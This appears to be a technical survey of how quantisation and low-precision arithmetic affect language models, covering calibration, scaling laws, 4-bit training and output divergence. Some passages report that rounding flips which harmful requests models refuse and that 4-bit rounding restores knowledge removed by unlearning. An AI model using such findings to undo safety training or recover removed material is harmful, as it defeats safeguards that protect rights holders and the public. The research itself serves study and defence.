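Quantising a model can make it less accurate without making it less confident. Researchers measure this mismatch with calibration error. They group answers by the probability the model gave them, then average the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in each group. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-weight model answering multiple-choice questions had an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 49% at 16 bits. Plain rounding to 4 bits left its confidence at 68% but cut its accuracy to 35%, so its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.33. For a 1.7-billion-weight model, the rise was smaller, from 0.24 to 0.28.

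*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) cautions that calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers, and can also change if a model leans towards one answer option. Grouping doesn't explain the rise in the 0.6-billion-weight model's calibration error, because the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy grew by the same amount. But such large effects may be limited to small models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found little change in average confidence for most combinations of model and task, with a few drops of 10–13% at 4 bits.

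Confidence matters most in systems that answer only when the model is sure enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested such a system on science questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. With the confidence threshold refitted for each quantised model, the error rate stayed below the chosen limit of 10%. Rounding affected the share of questions answered more than it affected the error rate. A threshold fitted to the original model is not guaranteed to keep errors below the limit once the weights change.

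Averages can also hide changes in which harmful requests a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests, rounding the stored keys and values instead of the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. But the model complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before, and refused about 16 that it had previously answered. With this many flips, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more in the overall refusal rate. Gemma-2-9B was much more stable, complying with just 0.4% of the requests it had refused before.

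Lowering a model's precision can make it refuse more requests or fewer. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, although it complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused. At 2 bits, its refusal rate fell to 34.7%. Earlier work summarised in *Silent Alarm* (2026) also found that rounding weights can raise or lower refusal rates.

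## Why models trained on more data tolerate less rounding

In 2024 two research groups reported that the more text a model is trained on, the more rounding damages it. The usual explanation is that training stores information in the weights, and a weight stored in 4 bits can hold at most 4 bits of it. Early in training, the fine digits of a weight carry little information, so removing them does little harm. After far more training, the model may depend on those digits too, so rounding them away does more damage.

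### How much information a weight holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much information a model stores per weight by training models on invented biographies whose information content they knew. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify. If a trained model gives the right date a probability of one half, one more bit would settle it, so the model has stored the other 15. They added up the bits stored for everyone's names and facts and divided by the number of weights, which gave about 2 bits per weight. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million weights, and none got above 2.3. A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures it stored about 1 bit per weight, so longer training does make a model store more information.

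*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. The researchers trained small models on more and more strings until the total amount stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models used hardly any of the extra 16 bits for storage.

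These figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with another family of small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per weight. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not store the data as compactly as possible.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight are minimum sizes for a copy that keeps everything, but a larger copy can still lose information. If a model stores 3.6 bits per weight, no 3-bit copy can keep all of it. A 4-bit copy has enough room in principle, but rounding deletes the fine digits of every weight without moving their information into the coarse digits, even if those hold almost nothing. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded models that stored 2 bits per weight, the 8-bit versions kept everything, but the 4-bit versions kept only 0.7 bits per weight. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar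 (2026) found no measurable knowledge left below 4 bits with the methods they tried.

A model can also be useful without everything it has memorised. *Bits and Memories* (2026) tested whether models could still reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Rounding a 410-million-weight model to 4 bits raised its perplexity by about 70% and cut its exact recall by nearly three-quarters. This test is strict, since one wrong token in 32 counts as a failure, but the rounded model also made its first mistake much earlier, after about 12 correct tokens on average instead of 28.

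### A formula for the damage

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 language models to find out how precision, model size and data interact. Most had 30 million to 220 million weights and saw 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. For models trained in 16 bits and then rounded with GPTQ, the increase in loss was about

added loss = 0.185 × tokens^0.51 / weights^0.34 × e^(−bits / 0.59)

This formula explained 97% of the variation in the measurements. Doubling the training data raises the added loss by 42%, doubling the number of weights lowers it by 21%, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The exponents for tokens and weights are fairly similar, so the added loss depends roughly on the number of training tokens per weight. Plain rounding and AWQ produced the same pattern with different constants.

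More data also lowers the loss before rounding, so the two effects oppose each other. The table applies the fitted constants to a model whose 30 million weights are rounded to 3 bits.

| Training tokens | Loss before rounding | Added by rounding | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.10 | 0.14 | 4.24 |
| 5.3 billion | 3.87 | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| 26 billion | 3.72 | 0.59 | 4.31 |

The original model keeps improving as training continues, but the rounded one performs best after about 5.3 billion tokens. By 26 billion tokens, the rounded model is worse than it was at 1.5 billion, although training took 17 times as much compute. Kumar and colleagues saw this reversal in their measurements of the smallest models too.

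For the same model, the turning point would come at about 29 billion tokens with 4-bit weights and about 25 trillion with 8-bit weights, so the effect hardly matters in practice at 8 bits.

### Effective parameter count

Kumar and colleagues use a related idea for models trained at low precision from the start. They treat such a model as if it had fewer weights, or parameters, than it really has. When only the weights are low-precision, the fitted formula is

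effective parameters = actual parameters × (1 − e^(0.30 − bits / 2.67))

With 4-bit weights, a model with a billion parameters should reach the same loss as a model with about 700 million parameters at ordinary precision. Low-precision activations and a low-precision KV cache each reduce this effective parameter count further, by a factor of the same form with its own constants. The table shows the effective count as a share of the actual count.

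| Bits | Weights only | Weights, activations and KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 19% |
| 6 | 86% | 61% |
| 8 | 93% | 83% |

Most of the loss at 4 bits comes from the activations. They had one scale per matrix, while the weights had one per channel, and a further test showed that the coarser scaling explained part of the difference in loss. The 19% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for formats with a scale for every small block. If training compute is proportional to parameters, tokens and bits, the formula implies that a precision of 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of compute.

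The effective parameter count predicts loss well, but this doesn't prove that low precision acts by reducing how much a model can store. On held-out data, it explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 74% for a formula that reduced the effective amount of training data instead and 84% for one that reduced both. Kumar and colleagues chose the effective parameter count partly because it was simple. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) has since applied the same idea to models with up to 3.9 billion weights.

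*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) divides the extra loss from rounding into two parts. Rounding the weights limits which functions the network can represent, while rounding the calculations that determine how training adjusts the weights only makes a good function harder to find. A single effective parameter count combines both problems, although only the first affects the network's capacity.

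### Forecasts for 100 trillion tokens

The other 2024 study, by Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used existing models instead of training new ones. The developers of Pythia had published copies of their models from many points in training. Ouyang and colleagues took 20 copies of each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits. With further methods and model families, they studied more than 1,500 rounded copies. Their formula is

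added loss = 0.017 × tokens^0.53 / (weights^0.23 × bits^5.5)

The exponent for tokens is almost the same as Kumar and colleagues'. Ouyang and colleagues then used the formula to estimate how much training it would take for 4-bit rounding to add 0.2 to the loss, which raises perplexity by 22%. They estimated 4.5 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, 17 trillion for 70 billion weights and 48 trillion for 405 billion. They also predicted that rounding to 2 or 3 bits would severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

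The formula is based on Pythia copies trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so the last forecast extends the trend to almost 500 times as much data and to a model 34 times larger than the largest one tested. Kumar and colleagues tested rounding only up to about 900 tokens per weight, and they warn that their constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and data.

Even within Pythia, the trend isn't always smooth. Armstrong found that the loss added by 4-bit rounding in the 160-million-weight model grew about 17-fold during the second half of training. The number of tokens only doubled in that period, which should have raised the added loss by less than 50% under the formula. Ouyang and colleagues had left out the last part of Pythia's training because the data was probably repeating.

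### The learning-rate objection

The learning rate may explain part of the effect that both 2024 studies attributed to data. Training usually ends with a low rate. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over most of the run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant and lowers it only near the end.

Later checkpoints of the Pythia models had seen more data, but their learning rate had also fallen further. Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights move a lot early in training and very little later on, and argued that rounding a later checkpoint therefore pushes its weights outside the range the model has adapted to. A lower learning rate also makes weights move less, so this explanation fits either cause.

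Kumar and colleagues let every run finish its schedule, which is a fairer comparison, but a longer cosine run still makes more corrections at low learning rates. They repeated the experiment on their smallest model with a learning rate that fell in a straight line, and the damage from rounding still grew with data. This rules out the cosine curve's particular shape as the cause, but not the low learning rates, because the straight-line schedule also lowers the rate throughout training.

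To test the objection, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues first rounded the weights in copies of SmolLM3 saved during training. The model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. The error from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at first, stayed roughly level until about 10 trillion tokens, and jumped when the learning rate fell. Under either 2024 formula, the error should have more than tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens.

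They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 million and 160 million weights. With a cosine schedule, the error grew with data as before. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it didn't grow in the larger model and grew more slowly in the smaller one. In a longer experiment, they lowered the learning rate of a 160-million-weight model after different amounts of training, up to 100 billion tokens. The final error was similar each time.

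These results don't rule out an effect of data. The 70-million-weight model still got worse with more data, and it had the most tokens per weight, so the capacity argument predicts the largest effect for it. The error of the 160-million-weight model also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant. And these controlled experiments used models as small as Kumar and colleagues'.

### Telling the explanations apart

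Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding did less damage to models trained with higher learning rates, even when the models compared had similar loss before rounding. The same was true of a 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model trained on 300 billion tokens. This suggests that stored information alone doesn't determine the damage. If it did, rounding should harm two models with the same data and the same loss about equally.

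The model's loss drops sharply when the learning rate falls at the end of training, so the error from rounding may jump then simply because the model is storing its finest information. Comparing models with similar loss makes this explanation less convincing, though models with equal loss don't necessarily store the same amount of information.

In another test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of recent copies of a 160-million-weight model trained at a constant learning rate. In 16 bits, the averaged model was worse than versions whose learning rate had been lowered, but in 3 bits it was better than all of them. Choosing the model with the lowest loss before rounding would therefore have led to a worse 3-bit model.

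Paudel and Sheshappanavar came closest to measuring the stored information directly. They trained models with ternary weights on invented biographies. Each ternary weight takes one of three values, so it can hold at most 1.58 bits. The data contained 2.25 bits per weight, more than the models could store. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, a 50-million-weight model stored only 6% as much knowledge as its 16-bit counterpart. Measurements during training showed that the models had learned much more and then lost it. Keeping the learning rate high until the last tenth of training raised the amount stored 4.3-fold, to about 25% of the 16-bit model's.

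A storage limit can't explain that improvement, since the weights had three possible values in both cases, but it may explain some of what was still missing. Kumar and colleagues' effective parameter count also gives 25% at 1.58 bits, although they fitted it only to models with 3 or more bits. The loss of knowledge during training also depended on the amount of data. A model with 25 million weights had no such loss when the biographies covered a third as many people.

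Current models were trained on far more data than those behind the 2024 formulas. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 2,000 per weight. With their original constants, both formulas predict that rounding its weights to 3 bits would add about 2 to the loss, making perplexity around seven times as high. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the model kept 67.5% of its above-chance accuracy at 3 bits with GPTQ. Accuracy can't be converted exactly to loss, but such a large increase in loss would be hard to reconcile with that score. The formula may still have the right shape, because Ouyang and colleagues report a good match after fitting new constants to Llama and Qwen models.

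Training after the main run can make a model easier to round. SmolLM3's 3-bit error fell when its developers trained it on longer texts, rose during training on general reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning, although every stage added data. The released model is a weighted average of two of these versions and had a lower error than either.

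## Training in low precision and updates too small to register

Training improves a network through many small corrections to its weights, and rounding can erase a correction that is smaller than half a rounding step. In BF16, the values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a correction adds 0.000001 to a weight of that size, the result rounds back to the old value. The next correction starts from the same value and disappears too, so a thousand corrections that should add 0.001 in total leave the weight unchanged.

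Updates this small are common in the later stages of training. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into updates, moves most weights by no more than about the learning rate per step, and that rate is often around 0.000001 in reinforcement learning. Larger weights need larger updates to register, because the gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the weight. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) found that in robot-control models whose weights existed only in BF16, rounding erased 79–99% of the updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 96–99.95% at 0.00001.

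### Keeping small corrections

The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, which works like the precise copy in quantisation-aware training. Near 0.02, FP32 values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy records a correction of 0.000001 almost exactly. Small corrections therefore add up in the master copy until they are large enough to change the BF16 weight that the network computes with. If a weight starts on a BF16 value and every correction points the same way, the BF16 weight stays the same for 61 corrections and changes by 0.00012 on the 62nd. The master copy takes four extra bytes of memory per weight during training.

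Stochastic rounding avoids the wait by choosing between the two neighbouring values at random:

probability of rounding up = (value − lower neighbour) / rounding step

On average, the result is the lower neighbour plus the step times this probability, which equals the original value. In the example, a weight 0.000001 above a BF16 value rounds up with a probability of about 0.8%. Out of 1,000 such weights, about eight move by 0.00012 and the rest stay the same, for a total of about 0.001, which matches 1,000 corrections of 0.000001. A single weight can end up further from its true value than with ordinary rounding, but rounding no longer cancels every correction.

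Coarser weights cause another problem. Training adjusts each master weight using the gradient of the loss, but the rounded weight is a step function of the master weight. A tiny change in the master weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and training would stop. The straight-through estimator avoids this by computing the gradient with respect to the rounded weight and applying it to the master weight as if there had been no rounding. DeepSeek used this method in the final stages of training *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rounding FP32 master weights to FP4 and passing the gradients directly back to the FP32 copy.

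The straight-through gradient is an approximation, and it can make weights oscillate. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.10, but the nearest grid values are 0.071 and 0.143. When the rounded weight is 0.143, the gradient pushes the master weight down. Once the master weight falls below 0.107, halfway between the two grid values, the rounded weight becomes 0.071 and the gradient pushes the master weight up again. The master weight then hovers around 0.107 while the rounded weight keeps switching between the two grid values.

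### Ternary models

With these techniques, researchers can train ternary networks, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. BitNet b1.58 popularised this approach in 2024. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes BitNet as using straight-through gradients and setting each matrix's scale to the average absolute value of its weights. For a matrix with the four weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07, the scale would be 0.25 and the weights would become 0, −0.25, 0.25 and 0. Errors this large would ruin most finished models, but training with ternary weights from the start lets the other weights adjust.

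Ternary models have grown since then. The Spectra models range from 99 million to 3.9 billion weights, and BitNet b1.58 2B4T is named for its 2 billion weights and 4 trillion training tokens. The ternary models of 2026 include Ternary Bonsai, which comes in sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights (*BitMTP*, 2026), and Maple, a reasoning model (*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, 2026). Maple has 20 billion weights and uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

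Models trained with ternary weights still lose some accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* that, at very low bit widths, the BitNet models perform better than models rounded after training but worse than full-precision ones. This fits the loss of stored knowledge that Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured in ternary models.

### Pretraining with 4-bit arithmetic

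Pretraining in NVFP4 or MXFP4 rounds the activations and gradients in matrix multiplications as well as the weights, which speeds up training. NVIDIA tested this with a 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* and a much larger one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports training a model from scratch with the design of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

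| Model | Weights | Length of training | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 12B model, NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion tokens | The same model trained in FP8 | Under 1% for most of training, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVFP4 | 550 billion | 20 trillion tokens | Short continuations in BF16 | Under 0.4% on average |
| gpt-oss-20b design, MXFP4 | 21 billion | 16,128 steps | The same model trained in BF16 | 0.2% |

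Only the last of these models has a counterpart trained fully in 16-bit precision, and its training run was short. The MXFP4 model's loss was 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 in BF16. Without a method that stops weights from oscillating, the gap was twice as large, and the model needed 20% more steps than the BF16 model to reach a target loss, rather than 5% more.

The 12-billion-weight model was compared with a twin that used FP8, so the gap to a 16-bit model could be larger. The two scored about the same on most tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model scored 62.58% against the twin's 62.62%, and its maths average was slightly higher. Its largest deficit was in coding, where it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects noise, which is plausible because the gap on one of the two coding tests is about four of its 164 problems.

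For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. At the end of these continuations, the loss of the original run, which used the 4-bit NVFP4 format, was higher than the BF16 loss by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%, respectively. Each continuation is less than 0.4% of the whole run and starts from weights produced by 4-bit training, so these comparisons can't fully replace one with a model trained in BF16 throughout. The 0.03% gap is also weak evidence that 4-bit training had caught up, because training became unstable around that point and the loss diverged in both formats.

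Its smaller relative, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), has 120 billion weights and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA switched a copy to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens and continued training it for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but accuracy on the test tasks showed no lasting gain.

By the end of training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7% of Nemotron 3 Super's weights. To find out why, NVIDIA trained a smaller model for 1 trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16, and the NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients. Many of the corresponding BF16 values were below 10⁻¹², too small for NVFP4 to represent alongside larger values in the same block. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained NVFP4 model to BF16, the number of zero gradients returned to normal.

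### What stays in higher precision

A model trained "in 4 bits" still uses higher precision for many of its numbers. In the 12-billion-weight model, the master weights, the accumulated gradients and Adam's running averages were all in FP32. The embeddings, the LM head, normalisation and attention's internal calculations stayed in BF16 or FP32. About 16% of the ordinary matrices, mostly near the end of the network, also stayed in BF16 or FP32. Training diverged when NVIDIA rounded every matrix to 4 bits.

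Nemotron 3 Super follows a similar plan. It uses BF16 for the last 15% of its layers and for the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values. One type of matrix uses 8 bits because too many of its values became zero in NVFP4.

NVIDIA also rounds weights and activations to the nearest value, but rounds gradients stochastically so that their errors average out. Each 16-by-16 block of weights shares a scale, even though smaller blocks would be more accurate, because training reads each matrix by rows to compute the output and by columns to compute the gradient. With blocks along only one dimension, the same weight could round to two different values, and the gradient would belong to a slightly different network from the one that produced the output.

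### Models released in 4 bits

Developers can also pretrain a model at higher precision and round its weights to 4 bits only in the later stages of training. They usually do this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many feed-forward parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts' weights take up most of the memory, so rounding them alone saves nearly as much memory as rounding all the weights.

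According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its two models with expert weights in MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The larger model has 117 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active for each token. Its file takes up 60.8 GiB, compared with about 218 GiB at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on one 80 GB chip. The smaller model has 21 billion weights and runs on systems with 16 GB of memory.

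Kimi K2 Thinking is far larger, with a trillion weights and 32 billion active per token (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI says it rounded the experts' weights to 4-bit integers during post-training because ordinary quantisation often substantially damages models that write long chains of thought. This made text generation about twice as fast. All the published benchmark scores come from the 4-bit model, so they don't measure how much performance the rounding lost. Developers were still releasing models with 4-bit expert weights in late 2026. For example, *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as having MXFP4 expert weights and 8-bit activations.

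NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) in both BF16 and NVFP4. It made the NVFP4 version by rounding the finished model and then training the rounded model to reproduce the original's predictions. Across 36 benchmarks, the NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy. The median doesn't show how far accuracy fell on the worst benchmarks.

### How the gap grows with data

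If training allows for rounding, does more data still make a model harder to round? Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 268 quantisation-aware training runs. Their models had 74 million to 595 million weights and trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. For 4-bit weights and activations, the extra loss compared with a BF16 twin was about

extra loss = 0.158 × tokens^0.0745 × (log₂ of block size)^0.778 / weights^0.219

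For a model with 595 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with blocks of 32, the formula gives an extra loss of 0.044, which raises perplexity by about 4.5%. The formula also predicted the results for a model with 973 million weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

The gap still grows with data, but slowly. When the researchers rounded only the weights, training on ten times as many tokens raised the extra loss by 43% on average. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula for models rounded after training, it would more than triple. The two studies used different models, but a difference this large suggests that a network can adapt to most of the effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also compared their formula with an older one based on an effective parameter count, in which the gap doesn't depend on data. For models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the typical error was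 19.3% with the older formula and 5.2% with the new one.

Activations caused more of the extra loss than weights, especially with large blocks. Most of the problem came from the input to the down-projection, where training reduced outliers but didn't remove them. Keeping that input in 8 bits cut the total extra loss by 20.5% with blocks of 32 and by 42.9% with blocks of 256. The errors from weights and activations were then about equal.

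### A fine copy behind a coarse one

All these 4-bit and ternary models predict with coarse weights, but training adds the corrections to a precise master copy, so it can reach a coarse final value through small steps. BF16 is precise enough for almost any finished model, but it can still slow down training if corrections are too small to change the rounded weights.

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to updates too small to register. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The answers come from a BF16 copy of the weights, while the optimiser corrects an FP32 master copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, October 2026) found that only 0.4–0.5% of the BF16 weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step. The master copy kept the corrections, so "discards" in the title is too strong, but the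 BF16 copy was 50 to 150 steps behind.

Precision can make a large difference after a single correction. Gao and Gao tested the model on 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. One correction raised the FP32 version's accuracy from 17% to 84%, but the BF16 version was still at 19% after three corrections.

Their remedy is to create the BF16 copy with stochastic rounding and calculate the gradient on the same copy that generated the answers. They also tried a non-random alternative, error feedback, which adds the error from each rounding to the next. When they didn't calculate the gradient on that copy, error feedback reduced accuracy to zero in all four long runs. The full remedy finished more than a point ahead of ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 paired runs, within a point in six and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points.

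The largest gain was on zebra puzzles, where the model works out who lives in which house. Accuracy averaged 57% with the new method and 33% with ordinary rounding. All three runs with ordinary rounding collapsed partway through, but so did one of the four with the new method. On most other tasks, the gain was a few points or less, and sampling error was typically 3 to 6 points. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and many comparisons used a single run.

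*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the mechanism. The researchers first removed numerical differences between the training and text-generation software, so that these couldn't explain the result. The first update left 99.42% of a 1.5-billion-weight model's weights unchanged in BF16 and 95.35% unchanged in FP16, whose steps are eight times smaller. The model also learned faster in FP16. The researchers then simulated BF16 with one, two and three extra mantissa bits. Each extra bit sped up training, and with three, which give BF16 the same precision as FP16, training kept pace with FP16.

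Stochastic rounding closed the same gap in models with 1.5 billion, 14 billion and 30 billion weights. Ordinary BF16 usually caught up later on the maths competition test problems, so its main disadvantage was slower training. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap in speed, but at high reward levels it moved the model's predictions about 1.5 times as far from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

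Responding slowly to training updates can occasionally help. In Gao and Gao's list-function task, the model had to infer a rule from examples. With the new method, it quickly learned to answer without any reasoning, and accuracy stalled at 52%. Ordinary rounding, which delays the response accidentally, reached 67%. Deliberately delaying it by averaging the master weights over about 20 recent steps before stochastic rounding raised accuracy to 71%.

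The master copy can perform worse than the rounded copy used in training, even though it is more precise. After one run with ordinary rounding, Gao and Gao saved the master weights in two formats and tested both on programming problems. The BF16 version solved 58.5% and the FP16 version 16.5%. FP16 preserved small accumulated changes that had never affected the model's answers during training, so training could not correct their effects. With the new method, the BF16 version solved 64.6% and the FP16 version 62.2%.

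### When rounding undoes later training

A final rounding can also erase changes that a model had already learned. Whether a change survives depends on how it is spread over the weights. Moving one weight near 0.02 by 0.0001 produces a change of the same overall length as moving 10,000 such weights by 0.000001 each. If all the weights start on BF16 values, rounding preserves the single larger move but erases all 10,000 smaller ones. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found a milder version of this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning. BF16 rounding removed about 36% of a widely spread change, measured along its original direction, but left a concentrated one almost intact.

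Fine-tuned ternary models can lose changes in the same way. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) showed that saving a model's master weights in BF16 can reverse most of the changes that fine-tuning at a low learning rate made to its ternary values. According to Gao and Gao's summary, this can erase most of the benefit of fine-tuning, but stochastic rounding can recover it.

The same mechanism can bring back information that developers tried to remove. Unlearning is further training that makes a model forget particular texts or facts, such as private or copyrighted material, while keeping its other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods designed to preserve other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before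 rounding the weights and 83% after rounding them to 4 bits.

In one case, the original model scored 99.8 on a test of how closely it reproduced passages from the novels. Unlearning reduced the score to 13.0, about that of a model that had never trained on them. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 8 bits gave a score of 12.4, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. GPTQ and AWQ also restored much of the forgotten material in the news tests.

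Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. On the four-weight grid, every value between 0.107 and 0.179 rounds to 0.143, so a weight that unlearning lowers from 0.12 to 0.115 keeps the same 4-bit code. When this happens to most weights, rounding the unlearned model gives nearly the same network as rounding the original. An 8-bit grid has much smaller steps, so more of the changes survive.

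*QUAIL* (2026) formally states that unlearning is likely to fail if most weights change by less than half a rounding step. This is a rule of thumb, because a weight that starts close to a rounding boundary can cross it with a much smaller change.

Larger changes survive rounding better, which supports the explanation. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the Harry Potter example, this lowered the score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model also lost some related knowledge it was meant to keep. *KUDA* (2026) unlearns by changing a model's internal representations and reports no consistent return of the removed knowledge after rounding to 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

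## How errors build up over a long answer

Once a quantised model picks a different token from the original, the two models are working from different texts. If every token flips with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at other tokens, then

probability that n tokens all match = (1 − p)ⁿ

If compression has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying identical, and a 10,000-token answer has a 0.005% chance. Real rates are often higher. For Qwen3-8B at 5.7 bits per weight, a little under 4% of tokens changed. At 4%, about 2% of 100-token answers would stay identical.

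The formula assumes that the flip rate is constant and that flips are independent, but neither is true in practice. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse.

### When two texts first differ

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models with 1.1 billion to 7 billion weights in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. They used the same hardware for both, and the models always picked the most likely token. Even so, between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and the task.

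Their results for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, allow a test of the formula. The model answered 100 maths problems in up to 256 tokens each, and 59 of the answers differed between the formats. A constant flip rate of 0.35% per token would give the same total, but the differences would appear much later in the answers than they did.

| Tokens written | Answers that differ at a constant flip rate | Answers that actually differed |
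|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 11 | 4% | 14% |
| 51 | 16% | 33% |
| 101 | 30% | 48% |
| 256 | 59% | 59% |

The middle column assumes that every answer ran to the 256-token limit, and shorter answers would narrow the gap. Still, the answers tended to split early or not at all. In the first 11 tokens, about 1.4% of the still-matching answers split at each new token. After token 101, the rate was only about 0.15% per token.

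The reason is that flips happen at near-ties, and some answers contain many more near-ties than others. Where TinyLlama's answers split, the typical gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001. In 30 of the 59 cases, both tokens had exactly the same score in BF16. At comparable positions in answers that didn't split, the typical gap was 5.9. The error in the hidden states was about the same in both groups.

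When flip rates vary between answers, long answers are more likely to stay identical than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all answers have a flip rate of 0.2% per token and the other half never flip. The average rate is 0.1%, but 57% of 1,000-token answers would stay identical, compared with 37% if every answer had a 0.1% rate.

Since so few positions are at risk, a small correction can help. Du and colleagues recalculated the LM head's scores in FP32 only when the top two were nearly tied, which was about 1% of the time. This raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63%. Recalculating at every token was much slower and raised it only to 60%. The correction worked because the hidden states were still close. When every layer ran in FP8, the hidden states had drifted too far apart, and the correction raised the share by only 1 point.

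### Different text, same answer

TinyLlama gave the same final number in both formats for 58% of the maths problems, although the texts matched for only 41%. The gap was much larger for programming problems. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs for 26% of them, but for 97.6% its two programs either both passed or both failed the tests.

A long answer can also change from right to wrong or the reverse, and these changes tend to cancel out in the overall accuracy, as they do in multiple-choice tests. Of 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 others only in FP16. Its accuracy was therefore 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, even though 19 results changed. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its results changed.

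It is hard to tell from a flip alone how much it will change the rest of the answer. In *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied quantised models that answer questions about images. At positions where the quantised and original models disagreed or nearly did, the researchers forced each of the two competing tokens in turn and let the quantised model continue briefly. The difference between the two models' predictions at that position had a correlation of only 0.23 with how much the continuations differed.

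They also tried adjusting the quantised model on texts it had written. Its output then matched the original model's for 3.5 more tokens on average, but its accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

### Variation without compression

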